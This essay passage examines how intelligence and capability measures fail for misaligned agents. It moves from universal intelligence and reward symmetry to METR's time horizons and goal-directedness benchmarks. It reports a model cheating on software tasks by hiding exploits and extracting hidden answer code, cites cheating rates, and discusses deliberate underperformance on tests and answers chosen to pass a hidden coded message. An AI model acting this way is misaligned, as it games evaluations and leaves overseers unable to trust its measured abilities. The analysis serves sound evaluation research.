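*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proves that universal intelligence can behave in the same way. The paper lets rewards run from −1 to 1, so an environment can punish an agent as well as reward it. Each environment then has a dual, which is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. Each agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if it confused rewards with punishments. In the workshop, the reward-avoider is the dual of the reward-follower.

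The proof has three steps:

1. When an agent's dual meets an environment's dual, the observations and actions are the same as for the original pair, but every reward has the opposite sign. If the original agent can expect 0.3, its dual can expect −0.3.
2. Suppose that every environment has the same description complexity as its dual. Both then have the same weight in the sum, so an agent's dual must have the opposite total score: Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π).
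3. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, because confusing them with punishments makes no difference to what it does. Its score must therefore equal minus itself, and only 0 does.

The second step depends on the programming language used to measure description complexity, and many languages don't have this symmetry. Alexander and Hutter show how to add it, given a suitable way of encoding the data. They require every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, where NEG makes the machine reverse the rewards. Any program for an environment then has a counterpart of equal length for the dual. They defend this by arguing that using positive numbers for rewards and negative ones for punishments is only a convention, and a measure shouldn't be biased towards it.

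Without the symmetry, an agent that ignores rewards can get a positive score by luck. Suppose each negative test in the workshop needed a program one bit longer than its positive counterpart, and so had half the weight. The clip-maker would then average 2/3 and the blunderer 1/6.

Alexander and Hutter present the zero as a reason to choose a symmetric language, and it is a reasonable score for an agent that blindly repeats one action. But under the theorem, an agent that used its observations to understand its surroundings perfectly and bring about whatever it wanted would also score zero if the rewards made no difference to its actions. If *From AGI to ASI* applied its reference measure strictly, with a symmetric language, a machine that outwitted all of humanity to make paperclips could fail to count as superintelligent.

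A real misaligned system might not ignore rewards so completely. It could treat them as information about its environment, or collect them because it expected people to give high scorers more freedom. Its score could then differ from zero, but would depend on both its capability and how useful the rewards were for its own goal.

### Negative scores and wrong answers

If universal intelligence measures performance, an agent that reliably collects punishments should have a negative score, because it performs worse than one that isn't trying. Legg and Hutter allowed for such agents when they called the random agent the least intelligent, at least among agents "not actively trying to perform badly". In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagine a "twin sister" of AIXI that minimizes its expected reward. This agent gets the lowest possible score, and they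 point out that this is just as hard as getting the highest. With rewards between 0 and 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a minimizer into a maximizer.

A strongly negative score is therefore a sign of ability. Alexander and Hutter consider using the absolute value of the score, which drops the minus sign and charitably assumes that the agent wanted the punishments. They note that this would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. They don't choose between the two versions. They regard the signed score as a measure of performance, and the absolute value as a measure of how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

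An owner who knew that an agent's score was negative could also use its ability by reversing the rewards, but the sign of the score may be hard to find out. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric language for which no program can work out the sign of every agent's score, and they leave open whether such a program exists for some other symmetric language.

In the workshop, taking absolute values changes the reward-avoider's score from −2 to 2, so it ties with the reward-follower. This is fair, since each finds the best plan for its own goal. The clip-maker still scores 0. Absolute values only help an agent whose goal is the opposite of the examiner's, and most goals that differ from the examiner's aren't its opposite.

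The same thing happens in written exams. Alexander and Hutter describe someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false IQ test. This is as hard as answering every question right, so we might assume the person did it on purpose. They quote Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who wants to lie will often tell the truth by accident, whereas a wise one can lie every time.

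Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions with four choices each and gets them all wrong. A system that guessed at random would do this with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Once the examiner has ruled out ordinary explanations, such as a marking program that can't read the answers or questions that exploit a common misconception, the system almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them, though it would only need to recognize one wrong option in each question, which is easier than finding the right one.

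Taking the absolute value of a misaligned system's score would underrate its intelligence. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and it gives 1 mark for a right answer and deducts a third of a mark for a wrong one, so that guessing earns 0 on average. A system that gets every question wrong scores about −33. The absolute value of that score is only a third of full marks, even if the system knows every answer.

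A score of 0 out of 100 would at least make an examiner suspicious. Another system might know all the answers but choose its letters to pass a coded message to someone who will read the answer sheet. If the message had nothing to do with the questions, the system would get about 25 right, as if it had guessed. It is in the same position as the clip-maker, and the examiner would have no reason to look more closely at its score.

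### Measuring how fast a system learns

Some researchers would rather measure learning than performance. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which put this definition into practice, are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorizing examples. A developer can't earn a high score on Chollet's measure just by giving a system vast amounts of practice, because the score depends on how much the system learns from that practice.

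Chollet's formal version has two phases. During training, the system produces a "skill program" for the task, such as a program that plays one video game. The program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system uses the feedback to update itself and produce a better program. During evaluation, the final program faces new situations without help from the system that produced it. The measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations require something different from the training. It also gives each task a value, which Chollet describes as subjective. For example, an examiner interested in human-like intelligence would value tasks that matter to humans.

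These improvements help anyone who wants to separate the ability to learn from what a system's makers put into it. But the procedure works only if the system tries to produce good skill programs. Chollet assumes that this is its "goal" and writes that "we do not attempt to model why" the system should pursue it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, likewise finds that his definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

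Suppose two systems practise in the workshop, and an examiner tells them after each attempt how many staples they made. The first tries plans at random and, on its fiftieth attempt, finds the one that makes four staples. The second works out how the workshop functions after a single attempt and makes four clips every time from then on. The second learned much faster, but its staple count is still 0, the same as if it had learned nothing, so by this measure it has acquired no skill at the task.

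### Whether reward can stand for any goal

Legg and Hutter anticipate the complaint about a fixed goal and reply that it "is not particularly limiting", because they place no restriction on what causes the reward. An environment can reward an agent for winning a game, solving a puzzle or making paperclips. Similarly, a trained animal may in a narrow sense only ever want treats, but a trainer can use them to get it to do all sorts of tricks.

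This is a good defence of reward as a way for examiners to set tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent wants the reward. The clip-maker would do very well in an environment that rewarded clips, but it would behave the same way in one that rewarded staples, so the reward doesn't cause its success. The examiner would also have to know that it wanted clips before he could choose the right environment. If he chose the reward after watching the agent, he could make any behaviour look perfect, including the blunderer's.

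Legg and Hutter come close to this difficulty when they answer another objection, that the universe doesn't provide rewards. They accept that reward is an interpretation of what has happened, and that in humans this interpretation is internal, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. They write that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they make this system part of the environment. They don't leave it to the agent because the agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time, much as a person might take drugs. But this means the examiner, who designs the environment, also decides what the agent is supposed to want.

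*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the usual theory of AIXI covers only agents that maximize an external reward signal, and extends the theory to agents with other utility functions. It proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, which is roughly one that gives very similar values to very similar histories. The planner with a replaceable goal therefore has a counterpart in the theory of ideal agents. However, an examiner can't use the theory directly to score a system, because it requires a utility function and the examiner doesn't know the system's.

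Whether the fixed goal matters depends on what the score is used for. Legg and Hutter write that they want to build powerful and flexible machines, and a machine that ignores every reward isn't much use to its builders. Likewise, a company that sells staples has no use for a system that will only make paperclips. But a low score is misleading when people take it as evidence that a system isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

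### The choice of universal machine

Universal intelligence has another weakness, which would remain even if every agent wanted only reward. The length of the shortest program for an environment, K, depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice has little effect on K itself. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But switching can still change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter knew this. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and they listed objectivity among the measure's virtues.

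Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. They choose a machine on which this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to pick the action leading to heaven scores more than 0.999, and one that doesn't scores less than 0.001, however well each would do in other environments. If AIXI would take the action that leads to hell, it gets almost the lowest possible score. AIXI is sure to get the highest score only when the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI does.

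A similar trick can give a stupid agent a high score. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, Leike and Hutter can find a machine on which its score is as close as they like to the maximum. They use an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends it to hell the first time it does anything else. They also show that if AIXI uses such a machine, it can keep following the policy to avoid hell until it expects almost no reward from doing so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

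These biased machines can be close to ordinary ones. To make AIXI follow a policy until it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, a biased machine only has to make ordinary programs about 10 bits longer. Ten extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a large object, but they reduce a program's weight by a factor of 1,024.

In the workshop, suppose the program for the test that pays +1 per staple is 10 bits shorter than the programs for the other three tests. The staple-maker then averages 3.98, almost as much as the reward-follower's 3.99, while the clip-maker still averages 0. If the test that pays +1 per clip has the shorter program instead, the clip-maker averages 3.98 and the staple-maker averages 0, even though none of the agents has changed.

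Alexander and Hutter suggest that this sensitivity could be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. Only an examiner who already knew what the clip-maker wanted could choose a machine to suit it in the same way. Requiring a symmetric machine doesn't settle the choice either, because the two-keyword method can make any universal machine symmetric. If the original machine favoured chess, the symmetric one would too, but it would give a version that rewards losing as much weight as one that rewards winning.

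## Test scores when a model cheats or does not try

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of software tasks, ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours. The scores differed only in how METR treated the attempts in which the model had cheated.

### Measuring ability in hours

These scores are 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for the kind of task that the model completes half the time. METR uses tasks that people have also done, so it knows roughly how long each one takes them. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, this is a logistic curve, and the time horizon is the point where it crosses 50%. The curve has the form:

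P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take people 2 hours, 80% of those that take 30 minutes and 20% of those that take 8 hours. The model might finish any of these tasks in a few minutes.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee points out that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't to constrain the curve. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

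There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Witkin objects that a computer has to be able to grade every task, which favours tidy problems over the kind people meet at work. A model can also exploit automatic grading.

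### Three ways to count cheating

METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

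| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The first row is METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. By the last row's method, GPT-5.6 can do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

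Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the examiner discards the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model had been honest every time, it might have succeeded in none, some or all of those six attempts, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

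The 20% is the right estimate of honest ability if the model cheats only on tasks it couldn't have solved. The 50% is right if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. The 80% is right if it could have solved every task it cheated on. An examiner who sees only the cheating can't tell which of these conditions holds, and the answer may well vary from task to task.

The first and last methods are also useful for purposes other than estimating honest ability. Someone who wants to know how much acceptable work a model will deliver should count cheating as failure, since they can't use a stolen answer. Someone who wants to know whether a model can get past a grader by any means should count it as success. Finding hidden source code takes skill, but hours are the wrong unit for that skill because they are based on how long people take to do the task, and a task that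 takes a week to do might take ten minutes to cheat on.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which cheating METR detects and how it scores those attempts, and any cheating it misses counts as honest success under every method. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The figure of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different score if someone rewrote the instructions.

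METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The conclusion was sensible, but the trend is weak evidence about any one model, and the scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

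METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that cheated undetected would also get a higher time horizon, and the examiner would have no reason to calculate three scores.

METR has since changed its tasks. It published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the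 results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The longer tasks should help measure models that solve nearly everything in the old set. Human judges also make some kinds of cheating harder, because the model has no hidden test program to inspect. But a model can try to impress a judge without doing good work. And when a model produces a useless evaluation, the judge still has to work out whether the model couldn't do better or didn't try.

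### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically has made a mistake in performance, but she still knows the grammar of her language.

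An examiner infers competence from test performance. The inference is usually safer from a success than from a failure, because a capable test-taker can fail for many reasons, but there are few ways to succeed without the ability being tested, and cheating is one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are hard to interpret because neither a pass nor a disqualified attempt necessarily shows whether it could do the task without cheating.

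Psychologists who study human test-takers have mostly looked at effort rather than cheating. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined the results of experiments, with 2,008 participants in total, in which researchers offered some people money or other rewards for doing well on an intelligence test. The rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations on average, or almost 10 IQ points, and by more among people with low initial scores. If that is right, many low IQ scores partly reflect a lack of effort.

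But critics noticed that the data included work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to charges arising from fraud in other research. Newer experiments have found much smaller effects. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported in 2022 that payments raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, across three experiments with 1,201 adults, but the effect wasn't statistically significant in any single experiment. People who said they tried harder scored higher, but this may be partly because people feel more motivated when they can answer the questions.

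The newer results support the use of IQ tests, at least for healthy adults who volunteer. These people already make a reasonable effort, so paying them raises their scores little. The results give no evidence about test-takers who choose their answers for some purpose other than scoring well.

Psychologists also test motivation itself. In a progressive ratio task, people have to do more work for each successive reward of the same size, and the researcher records when they give up. The anagram persistence test gives people letters to rearrange into words. Some sets of letters have no solution, so continuing to work on them shows persistence rather than skill.

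### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether language models slack off. By goal-directedness they mean how far a model tends to put the abilities and resources it has to work on the goal in its instructions. Earlier measures, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, don't separate this from ability, so a clumsy system that tries hard can look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare each model with an estimate of the best that the same model could do:

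GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

R is the model's result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. E[ ] again means the expected value. A model that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor, and one that performs at chance level scores 0. A negative score means the model does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the examiner has underestimated what the model can do.

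Estimating R* is the hard part. The researchers chose tasks that combine several smaller ones, tested each model on the smaller tasks separately, and used the results to simulate how well it should do on the combined task. All the tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the first, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model will measure each block several times.

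The calculation for this task has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record how far off it is. They repeat this many times.
2. They simulate a model that makes errors of this size for every block and then picks the two that seem highest. The true height of its tower gives R*.
3. They simulate picking two blocks at random, which gives R₀.
4. They compare both with the towers that the model really built.

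For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. The model has made half the improvement over chance that its measuring skill allows.

The second task tells the model how high the blocks are and asks it to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. The model has to think of possible arrangements, work out the height of the towers in each, and pick the best arrangement. The researchers tested each ability separately. In the third task the model also has to build the towers. One in five of its actions goes wrong at random, and one in five status updates comes with a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task adds the noisy measurements from the first.

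In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain. Several models did reach full goal-directedness on the second task, which only required thinking.

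Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Having to keep track of more text in the larger task didn't explain the drop.

Models rank differently on goal-directedness than on performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness on that task because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

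If goal-directedness is a lasting trait of a model, it should show up in other ways. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two simple tests of persistence. One test counted how many measurements a model took before giving an estimate. In the other, a tower of 15 blocks kept falling, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

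Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the first task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its results were far below the simulated best. An examiner therefore can't assume that a model has done its best just because the prompt asked it to.

All these models are now old, and the researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The method is the more lasting contribution, and the workshop can help test it. On the staples test, a random plan averages about 0.58 and the best plan earns 4.

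| Agent | Staples made | Most it could make | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staple-maker | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Clip-maker | 0 | 4 | −0.17 |
| Hoarder | 0 | 4 | −0.17 |
| Blunderer, if it understands charging | 1 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Blunderer, if it doesn't | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This improves on counting staples. The clip-maker's negative score correctly shows that it isn't using its abilities for this goal, so an examiner who sees it won't mistake a lack of interest for a lack of skill. The blunderer's score depends on what it knows. If it doesn't know what charging does, one staple is the best it can do, and it deserves a full score for effort.

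However, the table assumes that the examiner already knows what each agent can do. Suppose he tries to find out by giving the clip-maker the smaller task of making a single staple, and it makes a paperclip. He concludes that it can't make staples, so he expects it to score at most 0 on the full test. Its goal-directedness is then (0 − 0.58) / (0 − 0.58) = 1, and it looks like an incapable agent that is doing its best.

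Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. This is plausible for a model whose effort fades as a task goes on, but not for one with no motivation to do either kind. Researchers have found that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests, and such a model could do so on the small tasks too. An examiner would then need another way to find out what it can do, such as further training to recover the hidden ability.

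The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early might therefore be diligently pursuing another goal, and its low score would look the same as a lazy model's.

### Ability and propensity as separate numbers

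A propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way, can be measured for its own sake. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

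An examiner could use these figures to decide which time horizons to distrust, but not to correct them. In the example with ten attempts, the 60% cheating rate doesn't show how many of the six cheated attempts the model could have completed honestly. A cheating rate also depends partly on ability, because a model has to be able to find an answer key before it can use it. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Where they do, the examiner can rerun the test with such instructions to better estimate what the model can do honestly.

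The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have tried to estimate ability and propensity within one framework. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), they rate test questions on 18 scales, according to how much each question demands of things such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This is similar to METR's time horizon, but with 18 scales instead of one.

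Their *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds propensities, which need a different kind of curve. More ability should never make a model worse at a task, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, an overly cautious model refuses to delete a temporary file, while a reckless one deletes the whole folder. Each task therefore has an "ideal band" for a propensity, and a model is less likely to succeed if its propensity falls outside that band. The researchers shifted the propensities of several families of models and found that estimates from one benchmark helped to predict behaviour on new tasks. Ability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone.

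In the workshop, a scale of propensity could run from caring only about staples to caring only about clips. The ideal band for the staples test is at the staples end, and the clip-maker is at the clips end. Given its propensity, we would expect its score of 0 however able it is, so the examiner should not judge its ability until he has tried it on a task that suits it, such as making clips. As with the earlier tests, this works only if he happens to think of clips.

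## Measuring how improbable an agent's success is by its own preferences

Scoring each agent by its own goal avoids having to choose the right task for it, but requires a way to compare 4 paperclips with 1 staple. Utility can't serve as the common unit. As Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged. We therefore can't say whether a utility of 20 for one agent is more or less than a utility of 10 for another.

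In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he asks instead how likely it is that a random choice would have done as well. The calculation has four steps:

1. List all the possible outcomes.
2. Rank them by the agent's own preferences.
3. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of that share and drop the minus sign.

The result is the agent's optimization power in bits:

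OP = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

An agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes gets 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least as good. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits correspond to about one in a million. An outcome can score highly without being the best possible. In *Optimization*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Better cars could exist, but almost none of the ways to arrange the Corolla's atoms would produce a vehicle.

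In the workshop, we can count each of the 64 plans as one outcome. The table gives each agent's optimization power in bits, as judged by each of three possible goals.

| Agent | By clips | By staples | By energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Staple-maker | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Hoarder | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Blunderer | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |

Only 1 of the 64 plans yields 4 clips, so the clip-maker scores 6 bits when measured by clips. It scores 0 bits when measured by staples, because every plan yields at least 0 staples. The blunderer made one staple, and 28 plans do at least as well, so it scores 1.19 bits if it wanted staples. The staples test ranked the blunderer above the clip-maker, but the clip-maker is far ahead when each is measured by its own goal.

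The comparison is fair partly because clips and staples are equally hard to make in this workshop. Suppose another agent wants at least one clip and doesn't care about having more. Any of 28 plans would satisfy it completely, so even if it understood the workshop perfectly, it could never score more than 1.19 bits, the same as the blunderer.

### Working out what an agent prefers

The examiner also has to know which column of the table to use. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Optimization*, objected that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preference. Even the blunderer would get 6 bits if it had wanted exactly the plan it carried out.

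Yudkowsky replies that we should attribute a goal to something only if this shortens our description of what it does. To claim that a mind wanted 30 coin flips to land in a particular random-looking order, we would need 30 bits to specify the order, as many as we need to describe the flips themselves.

The same accounting works in the workshop, where it takes 6 bits to pick out one plan from 64. Claiming that the blunderer wanted its exact plan saves nothing. Now suppose the examiner considers only four simple goals, so that naming one takes 2 bits. If he says that the clip-maker wants clips and gets as many as possible, he has identified its plan and saved 6 bits at a cost of 2. If he says that the blunderer wants staples and gets at least one, he saves 1.19 bits, which is less than the cost. (Describing how good each agent is would cost a little more.)

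With a longer record, the examiner can use part of it to infer the agent's goal and ability, and the rest to check his predictions. Yudkowsky thinks this usually works because most things we describe as having preferences keep them for longer than we observe them. It works less well for a system that acts differently during tests. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure for agents with unknown goals, which she relates to optimization power.

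An improbable success also isn't always evidence that an agent was trying. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a 10-bit result where any agent would have achieved at least 100 bits. Chance produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries, but an agent would never produce it, so chance is the better explanation.

The philosopher Nick Land has a related idea, that intelligence shows in the avoidance of probable outcomes. Improbability alone isn't enough, because the examiner also needs to know the agent's preferences. A random plan yields exactly one staple 21 times in 64 and four clips only once, so the clip-maker's result is much less probable than the blunderer's. But waiting three times also produces a 1-in-64 result, because no other plan leaves exactly 1 unit of energy. Judged only by improbability, doing nothing would be as intelligent as making four clips.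 An examiner who knows that the agent wanted clips can avoid this mistake by using its preference order.

### Choosing the baseline

The scores also depend on what we count as one outcome. The 64 plans lead to only ten different results: 1, 2 or 4 clips; 1, 2 or 4 staples; and 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of energy with nothing made. We could treat these ten as equally likely, or we could group the plans only by how much of the agent's preferred product they yield.

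| Equally likely outcomes | Clip-maker, by clips | Blunderer, by staples |
|---|---|---|
| 64 plans | 6 bits | 1.19 bits |
| 10 results | 3.32 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 4 amounts of the product (0, 1, 2 or 4) | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |

The clip-maker still scores higher than the blunderer, but its lead shrinks from 4.81 bits to 1.58. In a larger world there may be no natural list of outcomes to count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability for each outcome, based on what would happen if the agent didn't act or took some default action.

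The right default is hard to choose. Alex Altair, in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), asks whether the agent's matter should be missing from the imagined world, or present but inactive. If the default in the workshop is to wait three times, even one clip or staple has a probability of zero, so the clip-maker and the blunderer both get infinitely many bits. If a timer would charge twice and make clips whenever nobody interfered, four clips would be certain anyway, so the clip-maker would get 0 bits. That score fairly measures how much difference the clip-maker made, but not its skill, which is the same in both workshops.

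A powerful position can also look like skill. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines one button that creates the best world you can think of and another that gives you a taco. Pressing the first produces a far more improbable outcome, though both are equally easy to press.

A reader suggested one solution to Altair: replace only the agent's output with random noise and leave the rest of the world unchanged. A random press would hit the better button half the time, so choosing it is worth 1 bit. A paralysed person wouldn't count as less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would raise it. Counting the workshop's plans equally is the same method.

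Altair objects that natural selection and forest fires have no clear list of outputs. He adds that random outputs can do a lot of harm. Random signals would make a car jerk around and hit things, whereas a car with no ability would just sit there. The reader answers that zero intelligence looks like a car with someone blindly fiddling with its controls.

Random noise is a very low baseline for a language model, since it would almost never produce a readable answer. People use a higher baseline, and Yudkowsky observes that we give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to us, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find them. He thinks this is one reason people say that AI has made no progress. An examiner could use an ordinary model's answers as the baseline, but the score would then measure how far a system surpasses that model.

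*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that the examiner is also free to choose when to rank the outcome. After two moves in the workshop, the clip-maker has charged twice and has no clips, so it gets 0 bits. The blunderer already has its staple, an outcome that 6 of the 16 possible pairs of moves would produce, so it gets 1.42 bits. An examiner who stopped there would again put the blunderer ahead, even though he was judging each agent by its own goal.

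### Luck

An agent that picks its plan at random will get the full 6 bits, measured by clips, once in 64 tries. Luck matters even more if the world involves chance. Suppose anyone with 4 clips may exchange them for a ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000 clips. A random agent that takes this bet half the time when it can will end up with 1,000 clips once in 128,000 tries. A clip-maker that takes the bet and wins gets about 17 bits, even though it gave up 4 clips for a ticket worth only 1 clip on average.

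Yudkowsky's remedy is to rank plans by expected utility. If utility is the number of clips, staking everything on the ticket has the same expected utility as making one clip. The gamble scores 1.19 bits whether the ticket wins or loses. Keeping the 4 clips scores 7 bits, because a random agent would make and keep them only once in 128 tries.

This version requires a utility function, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking. The examiner also has to know the true odds. If the agent knows them better, the examiner may mistake a good plan for a reckless one. Yudkowsky says the main sign of this would be an agent that consistently did better than the examiner expected.

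*Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles chance differently, by averaging the bits over all the outcomes an action might have. This can give a higher score to an action the agent values less. A 24% chance of 4 clips, with no clips otherwise, is worth 0.96 clips to the agent and averages 1.44 bits. One clip for certain is worth slightly more to the agent but scores only 1.19 bits.

### Large and small improvements

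If the best plan in the workshop made 4,000 clips instead of 4, finding it would still be worth 6 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only a tiny bit better, "is not one to fear". One reader replies that in such a case the world doesn't allow much improvement. That reply defends bits well as a measure of skill, but we still need the size of the improvement to know how much the AI could change the world.

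Another of Altair's readers suggested taking the agent's expected utility, subtracting the average for a random choice, and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the random results are spread:

score = (EU − average EU) / standard deviation

Changing the units of utility doesn't change this score. The clip-maker scores 4.35 when judged by clips, and the blunderer scores 0.54 when judged by staples. If a fault reduced the best plan's output from 4 clips to 2.1, barely more than the next-best plan's 2, the clip-maker's score would fall to 2.26, while its optimization power would stay at 6 bits. The score still depends on the baseline, but it distinguishes a large improvement from a small one.

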